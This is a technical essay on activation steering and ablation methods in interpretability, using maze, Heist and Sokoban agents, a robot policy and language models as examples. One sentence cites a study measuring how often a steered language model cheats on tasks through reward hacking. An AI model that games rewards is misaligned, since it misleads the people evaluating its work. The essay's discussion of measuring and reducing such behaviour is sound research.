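Many edits that work are far outside the normal range. Channel 55 usually peaks at about 0.6 on the cheese and is around −0.2 elsewhere. The maze researchers set one position to +5.5 because higher values redirected the mouse more effectively. The edit's shape is also unnatural, since it is a single spike and real cheese produces a patch of positive values. If the maze contains real cheese, the edited channel marks two places at once, which never happens without the edit in a maze with one piece of cheese. To test whether the channel's negative values matter, the researchers also set the whole channel to −0.2 except for a spike of +5.6. The mouse responded to the spike in much the same way. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because this edit also erases the patch that marks it.

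The Heist experiments included similar edits. In a maze with a key or the gem at the end of each arm, the experimenter set one cell of one channel to each of a range of values and recorded which object the agent went to. Most of the successful edits needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

It is less clear whether adding a constant to the whole layer takes activations out of their normal range. In one channel of the late layer, the mean activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding 4.8, the constant that sent the agent to the green key, could therefore leave that channel's mean within its normal range. But the edit raises every activation by the same amount, whereas the natural rise is concentrated around objects as the agent collects them. The edit might therefore pass a percentile check but probably wouldn't pass a check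 on combinations of activations.

### Does distance cause damage?

An edit seems likely to do more damage the farther it pushes activations from their normal range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes this in its mathematical model of steering in language models, where a factor between 0 and 1 shrinks as steering gets stronger and lowers the language model's capability. The assumption may hold for a single vector at increasing strengths but not for a comparison of two different vectors.

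The maze researchers made such a comparison to check whether the cheese vector worked merely by disturbing the network. They added random numbers, similar in magnitude to the vector's entries, to the same layer. The arrows on the map became short and scattered, with no coherent route, whereas subtracting the cheese vector usually left the mouse with a clear path to the top right. They published the map for only one random vector in one maze, but the difference is large, so damage must depend on the direction of an edit as well as its size.

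Despite this result, damage could still depend on the Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier example, (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally long, but the second has more than four times the Mahalanobis distance because this measure accounts for the correlation. The random vector probably went much farther from the normal range by this measure, since it was drawn without regard to the correlations among the 32,768 activations, while the cheese vector is a difference between two natural patterns. A fairer test would scale several random vectors to the same Mahalanobis distance as the cheese vector and check whether they still ruin the policy.

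Other maze results suggest that some unnatural activations are harmless. Adding the cheese vector on the starting square doubles the cheese's contribution to the activations but had almost no effect on behaviour. Subtracting seed 0's cheese vector in seed 3, where it doesn't match the cheese's position, subtracts a signal that the activations didn't contain, and this also left the mouse's behaviour unchanged.

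The robot experiments in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* also included a random control. COAST multiplies the activations by a matrix that preserves directions prominent in successful runs but not in failed ones, and weakens the rest. The control weakens randomly chosen directions by the same amounts. On 26 simulated tasks, the robot policy π0.5 succeeded 58% of the time without steering, 80% with COAST and 55% with the control.

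The random control clearly wasn't harmless, even though its average success rate was close to the baseline. On the ten tasks the paper reports separately, it raised the average success rate from 36% to 61%. The overall averages imply that it lowered the rate on the other 16 from about 72% to 51%. Each figure is the best from a sweep of settings, which could explain part of the gains but makes the losses harder to dismiss.

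Evaluators can vary the steering strength and measure both how far the activations move and how the agent's behavior changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) does this for a language model, comparing the distance at each setting with how often the model cheats and how often it solves the task. The distances come from only five runs per setting, so they are less precise than the success rates.

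### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the normal range harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the experimenter is making a claim about. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change that layer's output. Changing an activation from 0.5 to 3 also makes no difference if later layers respond only to its sign.

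A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Their example has four activations that feed three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three units is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs. The steering vector, the average of the A activations minus the average of the B activations, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

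| Input | Activations | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first, with vector added | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, with vector added | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The vector makes the network choose A on both B inputs, so it succeeds completely when judged by behaviour alone. But on one of them it works through u₃, which is never active on a natural input. Moving those edited activations to the nearest point between the two natural A patterns makes h₄ zero, which switches u₃ off, and the network no longer chooses A. The steering on this input therefore depended entirely on the unnatural part of the edit. The edited activations for the other B input also form a combination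 that never occurs naturally, but they produce A through u₁, which natural A inputs also use.

A hidden pathway can also cause what Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change, which appears only in some contexts. They extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. The network still classifies the edited input as A while that number is below 0.75, but as C above it. Without the edit, the network chooses C only if the number is at least 1. Tests that kept the number below 0.75 would miss the problem. This is a reason to test maze edits with the mouse close to the cheese as well as far away. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a comparable problem in language models, where edits that stayed within the allowed loss on a chosen set of benchmarks could still harm abilities outside that set.

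Grant and colleagues suggest a procedure for telling the two kinds apart. The experimenter uses PCA to fit a flat surface through the natural activations closest to the edited ones, splits the edited activations into a part on the surface and a remainder, and adds only the remainder to many ordinary activations. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, the departure counts as harmless. For the mouse, the output would be the action probabilities. The procedure can't rule out dormant changes, because nobody can test every context. It's also useful to keep the part on the surface and drop the remainder. If the mouse still ignores the cheese, the steering doesn't need the remainder.

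In language models, the team found that three common ways of intervening on activations all pushed them measurably away from the natural distribution. For interventions learned by training, the team added a penalty that grows with the distance between the edited activations and the average of natural activations with the intended meaning. In a small artificial task, training with this penalty alone cut the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without it. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy.

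In the artificial tasks, interventions that stayed closer to natural activations also worked better on unfamiliar classes. The distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy across 30 training runs. Those runs used three different training objectives, so the objectives may explain much of the correlation. Grant and colleagues caution that the remedy reduces both harmless and pernicious departures, and that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

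### Where steered robots' activations lie

The COAST experiments compared the activations of steered robots with those from unsteered runs. On average, steering moved the activations towards those of successful unsteered runs and away from those of failed ones. When the steered robot succeeded, its activations stayed close to the success average throughout the run. When it failed, its activations either moved only part of the way towards that average or went back to the path typical of failure.

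The paper takes this as confirmation that these regions of activation space are linked to task execution. They are linked, but either could be affecting the other. A robot that has dropped a mug sees a scene that resembles other failures, so its activations will resemble those from other failures whatever caused the drop. Comparing steered and unsteered activations on the same camera images would separate the effect of steering from the effect of what the robot sees.

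The plots also can't show whether the steered activations were in distribution overall, because π0.5's activations have 1,024 dimensions and the plots use only the two directions that best separate success from failure. Steered activations could be in the middle of the success region on such a plot and still be far from natural activations in the other dimensions.

### A working control and an explanation

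An edit far outside the normal range can still be a good way to control an agent. If writing +5.5 into channel 55 reliably sends the mouse to a chosen part of the maze, and tests of its other abilities show no damage, it doesn't matter for control that the value never occurs naturally. The distance from the normal range is mainly a reason to test more widely, because dormant changes are more likely when the network is in an unfamiliar state.

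The same edit is much weaker evidence about how the agent normally decides. It shows that a huge value in channel 55 can attract the mouse, but not that a value of 0.6 does so when there is real cheese. The Heist experimenter makes the same distinction. They use extreme single-cell edits to explore what the learned weights can do, but rely more on setting activations to zero, which is within their normal range.

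A more informative experiment on the maze agent would copy the natural patch of channel 55 values around the cheese, which peaks at about 0.6, to another place in a maze without cheese. If the mouse went there about as often as it goes to real cheese, that would be good evidence that channel 55 guides it in ordinary episodes. If the mouse responded only to much larger values, channel 55 would still be useful for steering, but its normal role would probably be small or depend on other channels carrying the same signal.

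## Choosing between zero, mean and resampling ablation

An ablation removes the information that a component carries about the current input, but the later layers still need values in place of its activations. Most experimenters use zeros, the component's average activations, or its activations on another input. The choice matters because the replacement values affect the later layers, in addition to the effect of losing the original activations.

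### The three replacements

Let A(x) be the component's activations on an observation *x*, and let f(x, a) be the network's output on *x* when the experimenter sets those activations to *a*. The unedited output is f(x, A(x)). Mean ablation and resampling also need a reference set D of other observations.

| Ablation | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | f(x, 0) | What does the agent do if the component is completely silent? |
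| Mean | f(x, ā), where ā is the average of A(x′) over D | How much does the agent depend on the component's changes from one observation to another? |
| Resampling | f(x, A(x′)), where x′ is a random member of D | What does the agent do if the component responds to the wrong observation? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting the activations into two parts:

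A(x) = ā + d(x)

A component's output on input x can be written as ā + d(x), where ā is its average output and d(x) is the deviation from that average on this input. Mean ablation removes only d(x), while zero ablation also removes ā. If later layers depend on the component's constant contribution, zero ablation can cause damage unrelated to the loss of information about the input.

Mean ablation and resampling can also give different answers, even after averaging over many resampled inputs. Suppose an activation *a* is −2 when the cheese is on the left and +2 when it is on the right, and both cases are equally common. A later unit computes

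u = max(0, a) + max(0, −a) = |a|

so *u* is 2 whenever there is cheese on either side. The mean of *a* is 0, which gives u = 0. Resampling gives either −2 or +2, and *u* is 2 in both cases:

f(mean of a) = |0| = 0

mean of f(a) = ½ × |−2| + ½ × |2| = 2

With mean ablation, *u* behaves as if there were no cheese. With resampling, it doesn't change. Both results are correct, because *u* depends on *a* being far from zero but not on which side the cheese is on. The two calculations always agree if everything after the component is linear, which is rarely true of a trained network.

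### A channel that tracks the cheese

The maze agent's channel 55 shows what the replacements look like in practice. Simplify it to one cell of 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 in the other 255 cells of its 16×16 grid. If the cheese is equally likely to be at any cell, the mean of every cell is

(1/256) × 0.6 + (255/256) × (−0.2) = −0.197

Mean ablation produces an almost uniform map that closely resembles the map of a maze without cheese. Zero ablation also produces a uniform map, but every cell is 0.2 above the normal background. Resampling produces a normal map with the cheese in a different place.

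The activations then reach the later layers by two routes. One passes through the next block of the network, which begins with a ReLU, an operation that sets negative numbers to zero. The other is the residual path, which carries the unaltered activations around the block and adds them to its output.

| Replacement | Channel after the ReLU | Channel on the residual path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 at the cheese, 0 elsewhere | 0.6 at the cheese, −0.2 elsewhere |
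| Zero | 0 everywhere | 0 everywhere |
| Mean | 0 everywhere | −0.197 everywhere |
| Resampling | 0.6 at the other maze's cheese, 0 elsewhere | 0.6 at the other maze's cheese, −0.2 elsewhere |

After the ReLU, zero and mean ablation give identical outputs, and both match the output for a maze without cheese. They differ on the residual path, which leads to another convolutional layer. Suppose this layer adds up each 3×3 block of cells. The sum is normally −1.8 in blocks without cheese and −1.0 in blocks with it. Mean ablation gives −1.77, which is close to the background, and zero ablation gives 0. In this example, zero ablation moves the sum further from the background than real cheese does, and does so throughout the maze. The real layer has learned weights, so the shift might cancel out or matter a great deal.

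The mean depends on the reference set. In full-size training mazes, the cheese is always in the top-right 5×5 squares, which cover little more than 3×3 cells of the channel. Real cheese produces positive values across a patch of cells, so a cell in the middle of that region could be positive in nearly every training maze. The average over those mazes would then indicate cheese near the top-right corner, and an experimenter who used it would accidentally direct the mouse there.

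A mean over too few mazes causes a similar problem. If the cheese is in a different cell in each of *n* mazes, each of those cells has a mean of −0.2 + 0.8/*n*. With two mazes, both cells have a mean of +0.2, which passes through the ReLU. With a hundred mazes, the mean in each of those cells is −0.192, close to the baseline of −0.2.

### Zeroing and filling channel 55

The maze researchers zeroed channel 55 in dozens of mazes and compared the arrow maps. The mouse's attraction to the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and they saw no other change in its behaviour. They judged this by eye and did not measure the size of the effect. A small effect makes sense because ten other channels at the same layer also track the cheese. The absence of other changes suggests that the extra 0.2 on the residual path does little harm in this channel.

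The researchers also tried setting the whole channel to −0.2 except for a single spike of +5.6. Apart from the spike, this is almost exactly what mean ablation would produce. The edit still steered the mouse to the spike and, like zeroing, slightly weakened its attraction to the real cheese. Mean ablation without the spike would be a cleaner comparison, because the spike itself might draw the mouse away from the cheese.

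### Resampling the cheese channels

Resampling can show what kind of information a component carries, if the experimenter chooses the other input (the donor) carefully. Mini and colleagues suspected that the eleven cheese-tracking channels affect the mouse only through the position of the cheese. If so, copying the channels from a different maze with cheese in the same position should change nothing, even though the walls are different. Copying them from a maze with cheese elsewhere should change the mouse's behaviour. This approach is called causal scrubbing. (With a matching donor it isn't a full ablation, because the channels keep the correct cheese position.)

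They tested this on the decision squares of 200 mazes. The most likely action changed in 40% of mazes when the donor maze had its cheese in a different position, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same position. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the position of the cheese matters. Because some actions changed even when the position was the same, they conclude that the channels also have a weak influence through something other than the cheese.

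A second test, on 30 mazes, measured the average change in the action probabilities over all the open squares. It included eleven randomly chosen channels for comparison:

| Channels resampled | Donor's cheese in the same position | Donor's cheese in a random position |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

These differences look much less impressive by this measure, since 70% of the cheese channels' effect remains even when the donor's cheese is in the right position.

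Much of the gap between the two tests probably comes from averaging over squares, because the cheese's position hardly affects most of them. Suppose a maze has 100 open squares, and a change in the most likely action at the decision square moves 0.75 of the probability there. If nothing else changed, the average over squares would be 0.40 × 0.75 / 100, or 0.30%, for donors with cheese elsewhere, and 0.08% for matching donors. That difference of 0.22 percentage points comes from a single square in each maze, but it is more than half of the actual 0.38. In seed 0, resampling from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the probabilities by only 1.3% on average, but this was enough to make a mouse with two competing goals ignore the cheese.

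The 40% figure can also exaggerate the effect. If the mouse steps towards the cheese with probability 0.48 and towards the corner with probability 0.47, moving 0.01 from the first to the second changes the most likely action but hardly affects where the mouse goes. Measuring the total variation distance only at the decision square would avoid both problems.

The procedure may have weakened the second test too. The published steps call for a donor maze for each channel. If each channel had its own donor, the eleven channels would have marked up to eleven different cheese positions in the random condition, and contradictory signals might have less effect than consistent ones. With matching donors, all the channels would still mark the same position. Using one donor maze for all eleven channels would remove this doubt.

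The comparison with random channels is still informative, because moving the donor's cheese raised the effect of the cheese channels by 0.38 percentage points and slightly lowered that of the random ones. The cheese channels have a larger effect even with matching donors, perhaps because the researchers happened to pick influential channels. Results for individual channels are similar. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with matching donors and 0.31% with other donors, while resampling channel 52, which doesn't track the cheese, changed them by 0.06% in both cases. A better control would use channels that don't track the cheese but influence the policy as much as those that do.

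### When zero is a signal

In the Heist agent, strongly negative activation values mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and they fade as it collects objects. Setting a region's values to zero therefore makes it look as if the agent has nothing left to do there.

The experimenter steered the agent in the cross-shaped maze without locks by setting the activations to zero in three of the four regions. The agent went to the remaining region in every trial, although every path was still open. When the experimenter shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent avoided the zeroed regions whatever they contained. Zeroing only 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it away every time, and leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

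This is good evidence that the agent uses these values to decide where to go. But the edit replaced "still to visit" with "finished", so the experiment doesn't show what the agent would do without information about a region. An agent that lacked information about an arm might sometimes go there, whereas this one never did.

Replacing the activations with their mean over whole episodes might make an arm look partly finished, because the mean would lie between the values for unvisited and finished regions. Resampling from the same stage of other episodes would give the agent a normal set of places to visit, but for a different maze. If the agent avoided the arm only when the arm's activations were near zero, the experimenter could attribute the avoidance to those values rather than to the loss of the original activations.

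### Zeroing only the memory

Because the Sokoban network has a memory, an experimenter can remove the information a channel stores from earlier steps and keep what it computes from the current board. In their 2025 study of individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's stored value from the previous step to zero, then let the network recompute the channel from the observation and the other channels. The recomputed activations are closer to those that occurred in training than zeros would be, but the channel can no longer store a plan.

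Of the network's 96 memory channels, 59 had been labelled as path channels, which hold planned moves. Zeroing the stored values of these channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while zeroing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Zeroing random sets of 37 path channels, to control for the difference in group size, still lowered it by 41.3%.

It isn't obvious whether these falls are percentage points or proportions of the original solve rate. The agent solved 76.6% of medium validation levels in the team's earlier work, which gives two possible readings:

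| Stored values set to zero | Reported fall | Levels solved, if a proportion | Levels solved, if points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32% | 19% |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% | 69% | 66% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% | 45% | 35% |

The reported falls in solve rate are almost certainly proportions of the original network's rate. The paper describes them as falls compared with that network, and it reports a fall of 100% for edits after which the agent solved no levels. A fall of 100 percentage points would be impossible from a starting rate of 76.6%. By this reading, the agent still solves about a third of the levels without any stored plans in its path channels. It may work out easy plans afresh at every step, or rebuild them from what the other channels store.

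Taufeeque and colleagues used mean ablation on other parts of the same network, including its forget gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply part of the old memory to determine how much of it survives. Fixing this gate at its average lowered the solve rate by only 2.66%, so the agent rarely needs the gate to vary. Mean ablation doesn't show whether the agent could do without the gate's average effect, because an average gate still lets some of that memory through, while a gate set to zero would erase all of it.

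Mean ablation can also severely impair the agent. Replacing the whole hidden state, which contains the path channels, with its average left the agent unable to solve any levels. This removes far more than the stored values of 59 channels, so the comparison doesn't show that mean ablation is more harmful than zero ablation.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the replacement that does the least damage. Their work is on language models, but the method applies to any network. Let L measure the difference between the edited and unedited outputs, such as the action KL. For a constant replacement *a*, the average loss over the chosen inputs is

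g(a) = average over x of L( f(x, a), f(x, A(x)) )

and optimal ablation uses the constant *a\** that makes g(a) as small as possible. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* argues that an ablation can harm performance in two ways. Deletion removes information that the network needs. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network processes the input as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that did not occur in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the network needs the component's information. Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with a constant, which deletes all of that information, and chooses the constant that minimizes the harm from spoofing.

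Optimal ablation gives the lowest loss. Zero and mean ablation each use a constant, so their losses can't be below the minimum, g(a\*). Resampling draws *a* at random without regard to *x*, so its expected loss is an average of values of g(a), which can't be below the minimum either. Optimal ablation removes just as much information about the input as the other methods do, so any loss they have above g(a\*) must come from their choice of replacement.

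Li and Janson ablated each attention head and each multi-layer block of GPT-2 small on a task where the model must identify which of two people received an object. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. If optimal ablation is the right benchmark, zero, mean and resampling ablation overstated the component's importance by factors of about nine, three and six, respectively.

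In the earlier example with *u* = |*a*|, the optimal constant is either −2 or +2, because both leave *u* at 2 and give a loss of zero. Mean ablation would make *u* appear to depend heavily on the activation, although *u* never uses the information about left and right.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, the optimal constant depends on which states the experimenter includes. A constant fitted on the squares that the unedited mouse visits may work poorly on squares that only the ablated mouse reaches. Fitting a channel with 256 cells also means adjusting 256 numbers, so the experimenter should fit them on some mazes and measure the loss on others. The best map might even include a patch of cheese in the most common place, which would be sensible for preserving behaviour but would poorly imitate a maze without cheese.

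### How much the choice matters in language models

Most direct comparisons of ablation methods come from language models. They suggest that zero and mean ablation often agree when the average activation is close to zero. This makes sense because setting an activation to 0.0001 is practically the same as setting it to 0. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measures the correlation between the drops in accuracy caused by the two methods. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models with average activations close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero.

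Zero and mean ablation also gave similar results in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Ablating the five attention heads most important for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on those problems by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of about 6 on each figure. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in activations from a paired input rank the same component of GPT-2 small as the most important for recalling facts, although the size of the effect depended on the method.

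In other cases, the choice of method reverses the conclusion. In a 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, zeroing one attention head cut the activity of a feature that responds to repeated words by 57%, which made the head appear to drive the feature. Replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. For a different feature and head, both methods reduced activity by about 30%, so that link is more believable. The experiment covered a single layer of one model, but it shows how a researcher using only zero ablation could report a connection that another method doesn't support.

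The mean isn't always a typical value, so Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tried peak ablation, which replaces each activation with its most common value. In channel 55 this would be about −0.2 in every cell, which is even closer than the mean to the channel's values in a maze without cheese. They ablated random halves of the attention neurons in several models and measured how often the top prediction was right. For Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with the mean, 48% with zeros and between 18% and 27% with resampling. In an image classifier, the three constants had nearly the same effect.

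Their resampling test was unusually harsh, because most of the replacement activations came from random characters, tokens or pixels. Activations from another input for the same task would probably do less damage. Even so, resampling wasn't always the worst choice. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, activations from random tokens gave a lower loss than any of the constants.

### The case for means and the case for resampling

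Supporters of resampling point out that it uses activations the network really produces, whereas a mean may be a value that never occurs. For example, an activation that is −2 half the time and +2 the other half has a mean of 0. To find the network's typical output when the component is unrelated to the current input, they would average f(x, A(x′)) over many donors. On this view, mean ablation is only an approximation that takes less computation, and it is a poor one if the later layers are strongly nonlinear.

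The main objection to resampling is that every donor inserts specific false information. Pythia 2.8B, a language model, can identify which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When mean ablation destroys that information, the model is right 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling lowers the accuracy to 0% because the donor activations push the model towards a particular wrong sport, so the lower score doesn't mean that resampling removed more of the information. A natural donor can also conflict with the rest of the network, for example if channel 55 marks cheese on the left while the other ten cheese channels mark it on the right.

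An example adapted from Li and Janson shows how much the scoring matters. Suppose a mouse always turns toward the cheese, left or right, and gets the cheese's location from only one component. If this information were removed and not replaced, a sensible mouse would turn each way half the time, and the action KL from the base policy would be ln 2, or 0.69. Resampling instead makes the mouse turn the wrong way with certainty in half of the trials. The KL is infinite in those trials, so the average KL is also infinite.

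But if the experimenter averages the action probabilities over many donors first, the mouse turns each way half the time and the KL is 0.69 again. Averaging the probabilities first never gives a larger KL than averaging the KLs. The KL of the averaged probabilities describes the agent's behaviour over many donors, while the average of the KLs describes how wrong it is on average with a single donor. Experimenters should state which they used, because the two can differ enormously.

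When resampling over a whole episode, the experimenter must also choose how often to change the donor. Keeping one donor maze throughout tests whether false information can redirect the mouse, which may walk steadily to a place where there is no cheese. Changing the donor at every step moves the apparent cheese around the maze, so the mouse may wander. This is closer to testing what the mouse does with no reliable information.

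Whether resampling or mean ablation is better depends on the case. In the example with u = |a|, resampling correctly shows that the difference between left and right doesn't affect *u*, but mean ablation doesn't show this. In the example of the turning mouse, resampling mixes the effect of losing information with the effect of false information, while a neutral constant would separate them. The mean is a reasonable choice if it is neutral, which an experimenter can check by looking at what the value normally represents.

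### Choosing a method and reporting the results

The choice should follow from the claim that the experimenter wants to test:

| Claim | Ablation to start with | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can work with the component switched off | Zero | The same number of random components, also zeroed |
| The agent needs information that varies between inputs | Mean, or optimal if the mean isn't neutral | Optimal or resampling |
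| The component carries the position of the cheese | Resampling, with cheese elsewhere | Resampling, with cheese in the same position |
| The component stores a plan between steps | Zeroing only the stored values | Other memory channels, in equal number |

Zero ablation is the right test when someone plans to remove the component permanently. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it to see what happens when a group of attention heads is completely off, and treats the result only as evidence about complete removal. In that paper, mean ablation had often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. Zero can also be neutral in networks trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, because training has adapted the later layers to such zeros. In other networks, the experimenter needs to check whether zero is neutral. A histogram of the component's normal activations shows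 whether zero is typical, and comparing states where the activation is near zero with other states shows what zero represents. In Heist, this comparison would have revealed what zero meant before any ablation.

In a simulated environment, the experimenter can often construct a better donor than a random input. To ablate the cheese information in channel 55, the experimenter can draw the same maze with the mouse on the same square but without the cheese, and copy the channel from that image. The walls and the mouse's position stay correct, so the replacement removes little besides the cheese. Moving the cheese instead of removing it would avoid showing the agent an unfamiliar cheese-free maze, but would insert a false position. Language-model researchers use similar donors, though Li and Janson note that these can be hard to construct for text.

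Any single replacement can mislead, so an important claim should be tested with at least two. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments on language models with mean ablation, because zero is an arbitrary value for most components. The two methods should differ in the way that matters for the component. Running both zero and mean ablation adds little if the component's average activation is nearly zero, and in channel 55 the two differ only on the residual path.

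If the methods identify the same components as important but give different effect sizes, the report should include the ranking and the range of effects. If a component matters under one method but not another, the experimenter can look for the cause by comparing the activations in later layers with their normal range. A large departure under only one of the methods suggests that its replacement activations, not the missing information, caused the change in behaviour.

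The report should give enough detail for others to repeat the ablation. For mean ablation, this includes the reference set, the number of observations and whether each cell has its own mean. For resampling, it includes how the experimenter chose the donors, whether all the channels shared a donor, and how often the donor changed during an episode.
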